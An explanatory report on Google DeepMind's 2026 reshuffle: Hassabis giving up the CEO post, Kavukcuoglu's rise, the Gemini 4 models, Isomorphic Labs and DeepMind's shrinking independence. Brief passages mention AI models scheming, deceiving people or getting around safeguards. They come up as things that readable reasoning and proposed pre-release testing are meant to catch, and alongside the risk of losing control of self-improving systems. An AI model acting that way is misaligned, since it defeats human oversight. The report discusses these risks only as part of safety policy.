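When Turner was looking for a way to influence Pichai, he judged that Google would not care if 100 engineers quit, because in AI "talent is top-heavy" and a few people who are hard to replace drive each team. He reasoned in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that ten such people might be enough, and perhaps Dean alone. Dean apparently never threatened to quit, so nobody tested the theory. But Google had acted on a similar belief in 2024, when it spent billions of dollars to bring back Shazeer and part of his team.

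Senior people also attract others. The Next Web pointed out that Dean recruited Vinyals to Google in 2013 and again to Discovery Loop. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel, who had all worked on AlphaFold, joined the same competitor. Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, wrote that "more talent will be leaving" in an X post that Axios quoted and he later deleted.

Google returned to the frontier with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced eight weeks after the co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, left. Google had said before they left that it was already training Gemini 4, so they probably contributed a good deal to Argon. Models that Google began after August will be a better guide to how much it lost when they left.

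## Why Demis Hassabis gave up the CEO post, and what he does now

Hassabis stayed at Google in August 2026 but gave up running the laboratory he had led since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He and Google presented this as his own choice, but people inside Google told the Financial Times that control of the company's AI work was moving to California and that executives had become frustrated with him. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

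### The evidence that he chose to go

Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Semafor that his exit had been at least a year in the making. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had increasingly handed the running of the Gemini models and Google's consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu. Both people said that he was not forced out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred to be a scientist. When Albergotti interviewed him in June, Hassabis seemed uninterested in talking about Google's AI products, even the successful ones. He had recently been most animated about Isomorphic Labs.

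In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Manyika introduced Hassabis as someone who fundamentally thinks of himself as a scientist. His career fits this description. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that he founded DeepMind to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else", above all scientific problems. He sold the company to Google largely because Google's computing power would speed up that work. The best result so far is AlphaFold, which solved a 50-year-old problem in biology and brought him the Nobel Prize.

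As CEO, Hassabis had to do his science at night. He told Fortune that he spent his office day in back-to-back meetings, had dinner with his family, and then worked on research and creative thinking from about 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. But he had kept those hours for about a decade, so they do not explain why he gave up the post in 2026. In the same interview he said he had loved managing his teams and was very proud of getting Google to release products quickly again. He gave the interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the head of a laboratory was unlikely to complain about his job.

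On 14 July, three weeks before the announcement, Hassabis called in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* for an American body to test the most capable AI models before release. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories about the plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This supports Pichai's statement that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements.

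The project also fitted badly with being CEO. Hassabis wrote in July that people could manage the technical risks of AI, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which the field was not doing. He wanted the new body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary. Three weeks later Pichai told staff that Google had to accelerate. Neither man cited this conflict as a reason for the change, but a CEO who had to hurry a late model to market was in a weak position to argue for caution.

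### The evidence that control had moved away from him

The Financial Times interviewed a dozen people familiar with Google, including current and former staff. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, the newspaper reported that the change had been in the works for months, after executives became frustrated with Hassabis. Google was concentrating power in California to make more money from Gemini and catch up with its rivals, and co-founder Sergey Brin was gaining influence.

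People had complained about Hassabis before Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed. In mid-November 2025, days before Google released Gemini 3 Pro to wide praise, Reuters (2025) published a profile based on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people. Interviewees described him as a visionary scientist whose pursuit of advanced AI and desire for control had at times worked against Google's profit interests. Some also said his ambition helped Google keep aiming high.

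Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, traced the struggle over control to 2024, when Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because many were historically inaccurate. She wrote that Hassabis then demanded more control and got it, which is consistent with Pichai moving the Gemini app team under Hassabis that October. But less than eight months later, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, and no longer had to go through Hassabis to reach the person responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products.

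That appointment came in June 2025, about when Semafor's sources say Hassabis was drifting away from his duties, so it is unclear from the dates whether his withdrawal led Pichai to promote Kavukcuoglu or resulted from the promotion. The stronger clue is that two of Cai's sources say Hassabis had begun handing over Gemini as early as 2023. Google had only just put him in charge of the merged laboratory, so he probably delegated that work because he wanted to.

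His distance from Gemini may in turn have caused some of the frustration. In *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, Sen (2026) repeated a former employee's remark that Hassabis was rarely seen in the Gemini area of the London office and was "known but not seen". This is one former employee's opinion, but it agrees with what Semafor heard from people much closer to Hassabis.

### How far the accounts agree

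On the day of the announcement, Martin Peers argued in The Information that the news "doesn't mean much". He wrote that Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory day to day and that Hassabis would remain its public face and a visionary scientist. This is largely right about Gemini, and Hassabis told staff much the same in his memo. It is less convincing about the rest of the laboratory, because Hassabis was Kavukcuoglu's superior there until August and could overrule him. Kavukcuoglu now has the final say, including over research unrelated to Gemini.

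Semafor's sources and the Financial Times' sources also had access to different information. People familiar with Hassabis's thinking could tell whether he felt forced out, but not necessarily what Pichai or Brin wanted. Staff elsewhere in Google could report that executives were frustrated without knowing that Hassabis was already tired of the job. Albergotti's own report contains both views. One Google executive told him that people at the company expected the change to speed up development, because Hassabis had not been focused on the part of the business that decided Google's standing in the AI race.

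Hassabis's preferences cannot explain everything that Google did. Pichai could have appointed another CEO, but he gave the laboratory to a senior vice president in California, which fits the Financial Times' account of a company tightening its control. Most likely, Hassabis willingly gave up a job whose central task he had already handed to someone else, and Google's leaders were glad of the chance to tighten control. The evidence does not show whether he would have stayed if they had wanted the laboratory to do more long-range science.

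### What his three posts allow him to decide

Hassabis handed all his operational duties at the laboratory to Kavukcuoglu. He therefore no longer has the authority to decide what the laboratory researches, which models it trains or when they are ready.

As chair of Google DeepMind, Hassabis has less power than the chair of an independent company usually has. That chair leads the board of directors, which can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and Pichai chose its new head, Kavukcuoglu, who reports to him. In their memos, Pichai and Hassabis described the chair's work at the laboratory as advising on models and research. Hassabis can object to a release or argue for a project, but he cannot order Pichai or Kavukcuoglu to agree. His advice may still have a lot of influence, because he founded the laboratory and has worked with Kavukcuoglu for more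 than 13 years.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that Hassabis was moving into an "expanded role". The post of chief scientist covers a wider field than his old one, since Alphabet owns Google and several other companies, but he manages far fewer people and makes far fewer decisions. Pichai and Hassabis wrote of shaping the future of AGI, but neither mentioned a budget, a research team or the authority to approve other people's projects. As they describe it, the job is closer to that of a strategist and envoy than a director of research.

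Isomorphic Labs is the only one of the three organisations that Hassabis still runs. He founded it within Alphabet in 2021 and led it alongside Google DeepMind from the start. He is its CEO, and Max Jaderberg is its president. The company has outside investors, a headquarters in London, and offices in Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### His work on AGI and regulation

On 16 September, six weeks after the announcement, Hassabis helped to launch the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on how AGI could affect society. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). The three wrote in their introduction that the contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds as evidence came in.

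The first essays on the DeepMind Institute website cover both technical safety and politics. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption. Stephen Cave asks what kind of society people should want AGI to bring about. According to a disclaimer, none of the essays should be taken as Google's official view, which gives Hassabis and the other writers some freedom but also means that Google has not committed itself to anything they propose.

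The institute also republished Hassabis's July essay, which remains his most detailed proposal to governments. The testing body he wants would resemble FINRA, the American organisation that polices stockbrokers with money from the industry and under the supervision of a federal agency. It would work as follows:

- The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt.
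- Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.
- The body would revise its tests about every quarter at first, and would eventually write secret ones of its own, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

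Most of the money would come from the companies whose models the body would test, which is a weakness of the plan. Hassabis told Axios that a majority of the board should be independent. He also hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026.

The plan had influential supporters before he changed jobs. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, thought the idea had merit, although he had generally opposed regulating technology. Fortune also cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that proposal, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body.

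In October Hassabis brought forward his forecast for AGI, telling The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected it in two to three years. 24matins took this to mean 2028 or 2029 in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). He had long said five to ten years, and at the beginning of 2026 three to five, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026).

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, including original thought. He regards high scores on fixed benchmarks as improvement at narrow tasks. In February he proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which researchers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed in 1901 and see whether it could work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI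 Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI to transform scientific research first, particularly physics.

The institute's leaders acknowledged in September that AI still lacked consistency and creativity, according to Developpez.com's *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*. Hassabis's October forecast therefore assumes that researchers will overcome both weaknesses within about three years. The same article also quotes him as saying the probability of disaster is above zero.

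程 also quotes Hassabis as saying that it would be completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none. This seems to conflict with his call for compulsory testing. But 程 does not date the remark, which may come from before July, so it is poor evidence that Hassabis has changed his mind.

### Isomorphic Labs and its first drugs

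Hassabis thinks medicine is the best way to win the public over to AI. He wrote in his August memo that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world", and that curing diseases such as cancer would do so. He made the same argument in the October interview, according to 程. Isomorphic Labs is his attempt to put this into practice.

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body and change what it does. To design one, chemists need to know the protein's shape, where a molecule would attach and how tightly it would bind. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape, and AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that Isomorphic's own system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), also estimates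 how tightly a molecule will bind. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together.

The company uses these predictions to search for new molecules. There are about 10^60 possible small-molecule drugs, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎"iPhone时刻"* (2026), a report on Jaderberg's review of the company's first five years. Conventional screening machines take months or years to test between 100,000 and a billion of them. IsoDDE instead takes days to generate candidates on a computer and improve them over repeated rounds. Jaderberg reported that laboratory experiments confirmed the quality of the resulting molecules and revealed previously unknown places on proteins where a drug could attach.

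Isomorphic Labs has raised $7.7 billion for this work in three announced rounds. It raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, and on 17 November it announced another $5 billion (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the latest round, and Alphabet and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund invested again. The company did not disclose its valuation. According to Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year, and the second came during a wider sell-off of technology shares.

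Pharmaceutical companies are interested too. Isomorphic already worked with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and in November it added MSD, the name the American drug company Merck & Co. uses outside the United States and Canada. Robinson (2026) reported in *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* that MSD will combine its own data with Isomorphic's design engine to speed up cancer research.

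Isomorphic had not begun testing a drug in people when it announced the November round. In the Fortune interview, published in February, Hassabis said the company had about 17 active drug programmes, including some for cancer, heart disease and immune disorders. Some of the cancer drugs were in very early preclinical tests, which come before any trial in people. He hoped that Isomorphic would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year if those tests succeeded. In November the company reported positive preclinical results for its own cancer and immunology programmes and for work with partners, but gave no date for a first trial.

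The hardest part, testing the drugs in patients, is still to come. Hassabis told Fortune that a drug takes ten years on average to go from the discovery of a target in the body to the market, and that only about 10% succeed. At that rate, 17 programmes would produce one or two medicines. IsoDDE can shorten the search for a molecule, and better molecules may fail less often, but the trials will still take years. If Hassabis's forecast is right, AGI will arrive before Isomorphic can finish them.

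## Koray Kavukcuoglu takes charge of Google DeepMind and Gemini

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish computer scientist, had worked at DeepMind since before Google bought it, but few people outside the laboratory knew his name when he became its head. In the autumn of 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and one of them briefly topped a leading independent ranking. Most of the decisions behind the models probably predate his promotion.

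### Research career

Kavukcuoglu did his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, the type of neural network that made computers good at recognising images. With LeCun and others he wrote *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (2010), about training such networks to find useful patterns in unlabelled pictures. He also co-wrote Torch7, a program for building neural networks, which DeepMind used for most of its research until 2016. According to Constantin, LeCun calls him a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research.

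Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in about 2012 and started its deep learning team. In August, Pichai credited him with DQN and WaveNet, which were both team efforts. Kavukcuoglu was the second of seven authors on the first DQN paper and the last of nine on the WaveNet paper, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. David Silver, a co-author on DQN, and Oriol Vinyals, a co-author on WaveNet, both left Google in 2026.

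In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its convolutional network takes the last four frames as input and estimates, for each possible move, the total score the player can still expect after making it. DQN usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to keep finding new tactics. It then corrects its estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *r* is the reward it just received, max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best move *a*′ on the next screen *s*′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Consecutive frames look almost the same, which can make learning unstable, so the researchers stored up to a million recent frames and trained the network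 on random samples of them. With the same design and settings for all seven games they tried, DQN beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three (Breakout, Enduro and Pong). It was far worse than the human at games that needed a longer plan, such as Space Invaders.

WaveNet generates speech by building the sound wave one sample at a time. Earlier systems joined fragments of recorded speech or produced sound from a simplified model of the voice. Van den Oord and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a neural network to predict each sample from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole recording *x* is the product of the probabilities of its samples: *p*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁). Each second of speech contained 16,000 samples, and each sample could take one of 256 values. To cover a long enough stretch of sound, the network's layers skip over samples,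 and the gap doubles from one layer to the next. Listeners rated its English speech 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for recordings of a person. The first version was too slow for everyday use because the network had to run once for every sample. DeepMind made it much faster, and in 2017 Google began using it for the voice of Google Assistant. Gemini also builds its answers by predicting one small piece at a time, though its pieces are mostly parts of words.

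### Promotion and the move to California

Kavukcuoglu was the laboratory's chief technology officer by December 2024, when he and Hassabis signed Google's announcement of Gemini 2.0. Six months later Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, and he moved from London to Mountain View. موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a Financial Times interview published in Arabic by Al Bayan, reported that he moved to be closer to the company's leaders, especially Sergey Brin. Brin had come out of early retirement to work on AI, unhappy with how Google had stumbled since the release of ChatGPT.

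The move gave Kavukcuoglu daily access to the people who decided how Google spent its money and computing power. Constantin wrote that some people now expect Kavukcuoglu to succeed Pichai one day, but did not say who they were.

### What he controls

As head of the laboratory, Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, other frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Pichai did not publish a full list of his direct reports.

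Kavukcuoglu is also chief AI architect. In that post he works with the teams that design Google's chips, run its cloud service and build its main products, and Morris reported that it lets him help settle disputes over scarce resources. The scarcest are TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips that Google designed for neural networks. Two of Cai's sources had blamed a shortage of computing power for some of Gemini's weakness in coding. Kavukcuoglu now competes for TPUs as head of the laboratory and, as chief AI architect, helps decide who gets them, although Pichai can overrule him.

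Google DeepMind competes for chips mainly with Google Cloud. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that the two had long fought over them and that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won, according to 博阳 (2026), in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that teams would inevitably compete for computing and budgets, but that one team's gain need not hurt another, because the parts of the business benefit one another. Some of Google Cloud's leaders welcomed his appointment as good for turning research into products, according to a Reuters report cited by Jungco (2026), in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*. They stood to gain from a laboratory chief who would give them better models to sell, so their approval is weak evidence that he will get more chips for research.

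### Priorities since August

In his August memo, which Axios quoted, Kavukcuoglu put the Gemini roadmap first. In November he told the Financial Times that leading in AI was Google's top priority and that reaching AGI first was its constant goal. Hassabis, by contrast, had argued in July that the field needed more time. Kavukcuoglu said he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on the leading language models.

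The most visible change is the pace of releases. Google took more than seven months to follow Gemini 3.1 Pro with Argon, then released three more models in the next seven weeks. It also began to offer models for different kinds of work. Argon and Carbon are for hard problems, Hydrogen is for everyday tasks, and Neon is for work in between. Kavukcuoglu was most optimistic about Neon because of its balance of price and performance.

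Kavukcuoglu attributed the faster releases and the recent jump in ability largely to recursive self-improvement, which The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes as AI systems helping researchers design, train and debug their successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control some of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, because it could lose control of a superintelligent system.

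The laboratory was committed to this approach before he took over. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending at a conference the weekend before the announcement. Kavukcuoglu may have extended the use of AI in research since then, but none of these reports measures how much it contributed to Gemini 4. The explanation also helps Google, because the company has to persuade investors that its spending on data centres will pay off.

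Kavukcuoglu played down the loss of Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. He told Morris that such moves were very common in AI, that they had not affected the lab's work, and that its strategy and focus had not changed. He also said that Google was still attracting impressive people from outside and that training its own star researchers was its greatest strength.

### The Gemini 4 models

Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index had placed Google well behind its rivals in the summer, tested three of the four models at or near release.

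| Date | Model | Access at first | Intelligence Index | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected users; general release on 13 October | 53 on version 4.3.2 | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected users | 59 on version 5 | First |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | – | – |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Public | 61 | Third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |

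The scores for Argon and Carbon come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives Argon's score as 53 on version 4.3.2, but the company introduced version 5 on 27 October, the day before Carbon came out. Argon scored 50 on the new version, so Carbon was nine points ahead, not six as the table might suggest.

Argon recovered most of the ground Google had lost. On the older index it scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Artificial Analysis again counted Google among the top three laboratories. Argon improved most on tasks with many steps, where Gemini had been weak. It completed 57% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests AI at a computer's command line, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models, meaning that it more often declined to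 answer instead of giving a wrong answer. But it answered only 50% of the factual questions correctly, five percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google charged half price at first, which made Argon cheaper per task than GPT-6 Astra, but at full price it cost about a fifth more.

Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Carbon had put Google in first place on its index. Carbon had the best score on four of the nine tests, those covering difficult academic questions, scientific work, factual knowledge and automated office tasks. Used with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, it scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 62. The testers singled out this result because Google had usually done badly in that area. On a test of longer office projects, Carbon still trailed models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot.

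Google had last topped the index in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by only one or two points, and developers reported waiting two to four times as long for its output. Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* that Google first gave Carbon to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks, without saying when consumers would get it. Paying customers had received Argon only two weeks earlier.

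The next two models were more accessible. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), Kavukcuoglu presented the model as a fast, cheap "daily driver" for agents. Neon followed six days later and was open to the public from the start. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Neon scored one point higher than Carbon, cost 17% less per task at full price and finished in about 21 minutes instead of 36. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released better models, so Google had held first place for less than three weeks.

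Neon compared better with other models as a coding agent than it did overall. It scored 59, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which each scored 58. It cost $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. It would be a mistake to compare these figures with October's. Carbon's coding score fell from 59 in October to 55 in November, and Opus 5.5's fell from 62 to 58, which suggests that the testers changed the test or how they scored it.

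Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that use of Neon in Antigravity and the Gemini app was setting new daily records, but he would not give user numbers or market share. The scores are better evidence of Google's recovery because an outside company measured them.

### The August predictions

SemiAnalysis was the harshest outside critic. Within two days of the reshuffle, it published an article arguing that Google DeepMind was no longer strictly a frontier laboratory and that its chance of having the best model again was practically zero. According to 博阳, the firm blamed inefficient allocation of computing power and the loss of many specialists in reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in coding agents. It also argued that Dean and the others would never have left if they had been confident about Gemini 4. The firm still expected Google to do well by selling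 computing power, a view that Pastor (2026), in *DeepMind ya no es un laboratorio frontera*, summarized as Google winning in AI even if Gemini lost.

In *Gemini崩塌，Meta反超成为“AI老三”？*, 许 quotes Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher, who thought this could be Google's first real crisis in a long time and that no other company was losing talent as fast.

SemiAnalysis's central prediction failed in less than twelve weeks, when Carbon took first place. In July, the firm had also forecast that Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have better models than Google by the end of the year. On 18 November, only OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of Google on the Intelligence Index. SemiAnalysis had also claimed that Google lacked the conviction to pursue recursive self-improvement, the method that Kavukcuoglu now credits for Gemini's progress.

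SemiAnalysis was right about the model Google had at the time. Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out, and the firm had heard that it was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that was already old. But it was wrong to infer the next model's quality from that failure and the departures. Dean and Vinyals may have started a company for reasons unrelated to their opinion of Gemini 4.

Morris reported that Gemini researchers pinned the SemiAnalysis article to their desks as motivation and later demanded that the firm retract it. According to the interview, Google returned to the top of the rankings in November. On the Intelligence Index, Google took the lead in late October and had lost it by mid-November, so the researchers may have had another ranking in mind.

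### Who deserves credit for Gemini 4

Gemini 4 was already well under way when Kavukcuoglu took over, eight weeks before Google announced Argon. Hassabis had cited its progress in his August memo, and 许 wrote that Google had begun training it by late July. A laboratory needs months to prepare the data for a frontier model, train it, refine its behaviour and test its safety. The new management could have finished the model and changed how it behaves in eight weeks, but could hardly have planned and built it.

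Kavukcuoglu told Morris in late November that Google had not become good overnight. He said it had decided what to invest in six or seven months earlier and made the right bets, which then succeeded one by one. That dates the decisions to around late April or May, when Hassabis was still CEO, and Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were still co-leads. Google had also set up its special coding team that spring, and Gemini 4 improved most clearly in coding agents.

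His account plays down the reshuffle but reflects well on him, because he was already supervising Gemini when Google made those bets, as Cai's sources confirm. As chief technology officer and chief AI architect, he has a good claim to much of the credit, but by the same argument he is also responsible for the failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

The departed co-leads also deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to judge how much each one deserves. Peers wrote in The Information that, according to a colleague, people inside Google thought Dean had become less central to Gemini, though staff still revered him. That was office talk, and it did not concern Vinyals or Shazeer. Shazeer left in June, after the decisions that Kavukcuoglu described but more than three months before Argon.

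The reshuffle had more time to affect the later models. Neon appeared fifteen weeks after the announcement, and by then Kavukcuoglu had the final say over which models to finish, how much computing power to give them and when to release them. That may have helped Google release Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon so quickly. But the bets from the spring and AI tools that speed up research would have had the same effect under the old arrangement.

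## DeepMind's shrinking independence inside Google

DeepMind's founders tried for years to limit Google's control of their laboratory, first through the terms of the 2014 sale and then by asking for a separate legal structure. Well before Hassabis gave up the CEO post, they had lost most of what they had won. Cai described the August 2026 reshuffle as a further loss of the autonomy that Google had been reducing since it bought the company.

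**Who decided at each stage**

| Period | Research | Products | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2014 sale | DeepMind's founders | DeepMind for its own projects, such as health software; Google for the rest | An Ethics Board with control of any future AGI, according to anonymous sources |
| After the talks failed in 2021 | DeepMind, under Hassabis | Google | A review council staffed mostly by senior Google executives |
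| After the 2023 merger | Hassabis, for the merged lab | Google's product groups; from late 2024 the lab also ran the Gemini app | A forum inside the lab approved model releases, by Google's account of early 2026 |
| After August 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Pichai | Kavukcuoglu for the Gemini app; Google's product groups for the rest | No new arrangement announced; Kavukcuoglu has the final say on the lab's major decisions |

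### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Hassabis did not have to sell DeepMind. It had plenty of cash, and he had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, Hodson reported that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give him Google's money and computing power without losing control. Under these terms, DeepMind would operate as a separate entity, and Google could not take over its intellectual property unilaterally. Hassabis also insisted on staying in London.

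The most unusual term was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind built. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, though nobody could test that while AGI did not exist. Another person, close to both companies, said that all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the board's full membership was still secret in 2019.

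Hassabis also said, in a remark Turner quotes, that the sale agreement barred the use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Turner thinks Google broke this promise by letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. But Gemini came from the merged laboratory, not the old company, so whether the term covered it depends on the wording of the contract, which is not public.

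Google mostly left DeepMind alone for the first few years. Many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want them to end up at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's victories at Go also brought good publicity. But DeepMind depended on Google's money. In 2017 it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million.

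DeepMind lost its health division in November 2018, when Google absorbed it into the new Google Health unit. Suleyman had set up the division in 2016 to build Streams, software that would warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened, and had promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or products. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice of the move. It said that everyone had agreed to the move and that no contract would transfer without the hospital's consent.

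Suleyman had also appointed a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. They could criticise its decisions openly but not block them. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, according to people familiar with the matter. He had asked for the powers of a company's non-executive directors. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said its members' freedom to speak openly had made it more radical than Bracken expected.

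### The talks that failed in 2021

Hassabis wanted a structure that Google could not change at will. When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, he tried to make DeepMind a stand-alone Alphabet company, according to people familiar with the effort. Alphabet executives refused because they considered AI too strategic to separate from Google and because Google was DeepMind's only customer. DeepMind's leaders kept trying, and in 2017 they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away.

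In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks with Google about its independence were over. Parmy Olson reported this in The Wall Street Journal the next month. According to The Verge's article on her report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the founders had proposed a nonprofit legal structure for DeepMind because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019.

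Google also gained control of ethical oversight. Olson reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. She did not report what happened to the 2014 Ethics Board. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company still had "operational autonomy", which was much less than its founders had asked for. They could still choose what to research, but Google owned the results.

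### What the 2023 merger changed

DeepMind became less independent when it merged with Google Brain in 2023, even though the merger gave Hassabis more power inside Google. DeepMind had previously been able to concentrate on research and leave products largely to Google, but the merged lab had to build Gemini for Google's products.

By then Hassabis had also changed his mind about how to keep AI safe. He told his biographer, in remarks quoted by Turner, that he had at first wanted "trustless" arrangements, which would work even if the parties did not trust each other. He later focused on building trust instead, so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up.

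Turner argues that the seat achieved very little. Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post announcing Google's revised AI principles, and later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". The Pentagon agreement followed in 2026, with no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Even so, the safeguard was no longer contractual and now depended on his influence.

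### What changed in August 2026

Three engineers at the lab told Nolan that losing Hassabis as CEO without getting a new one meant that Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called this a "small step", but part of a trend, and said many people were upset about losing both Hassabis and "some of the separation from Alphabet and identity as DeepMind". Some employees raised the same concern with Axios. The loss of the CEO title is largely symbolic, since Google DeepMind was already a unit of Google when it had a CEO.

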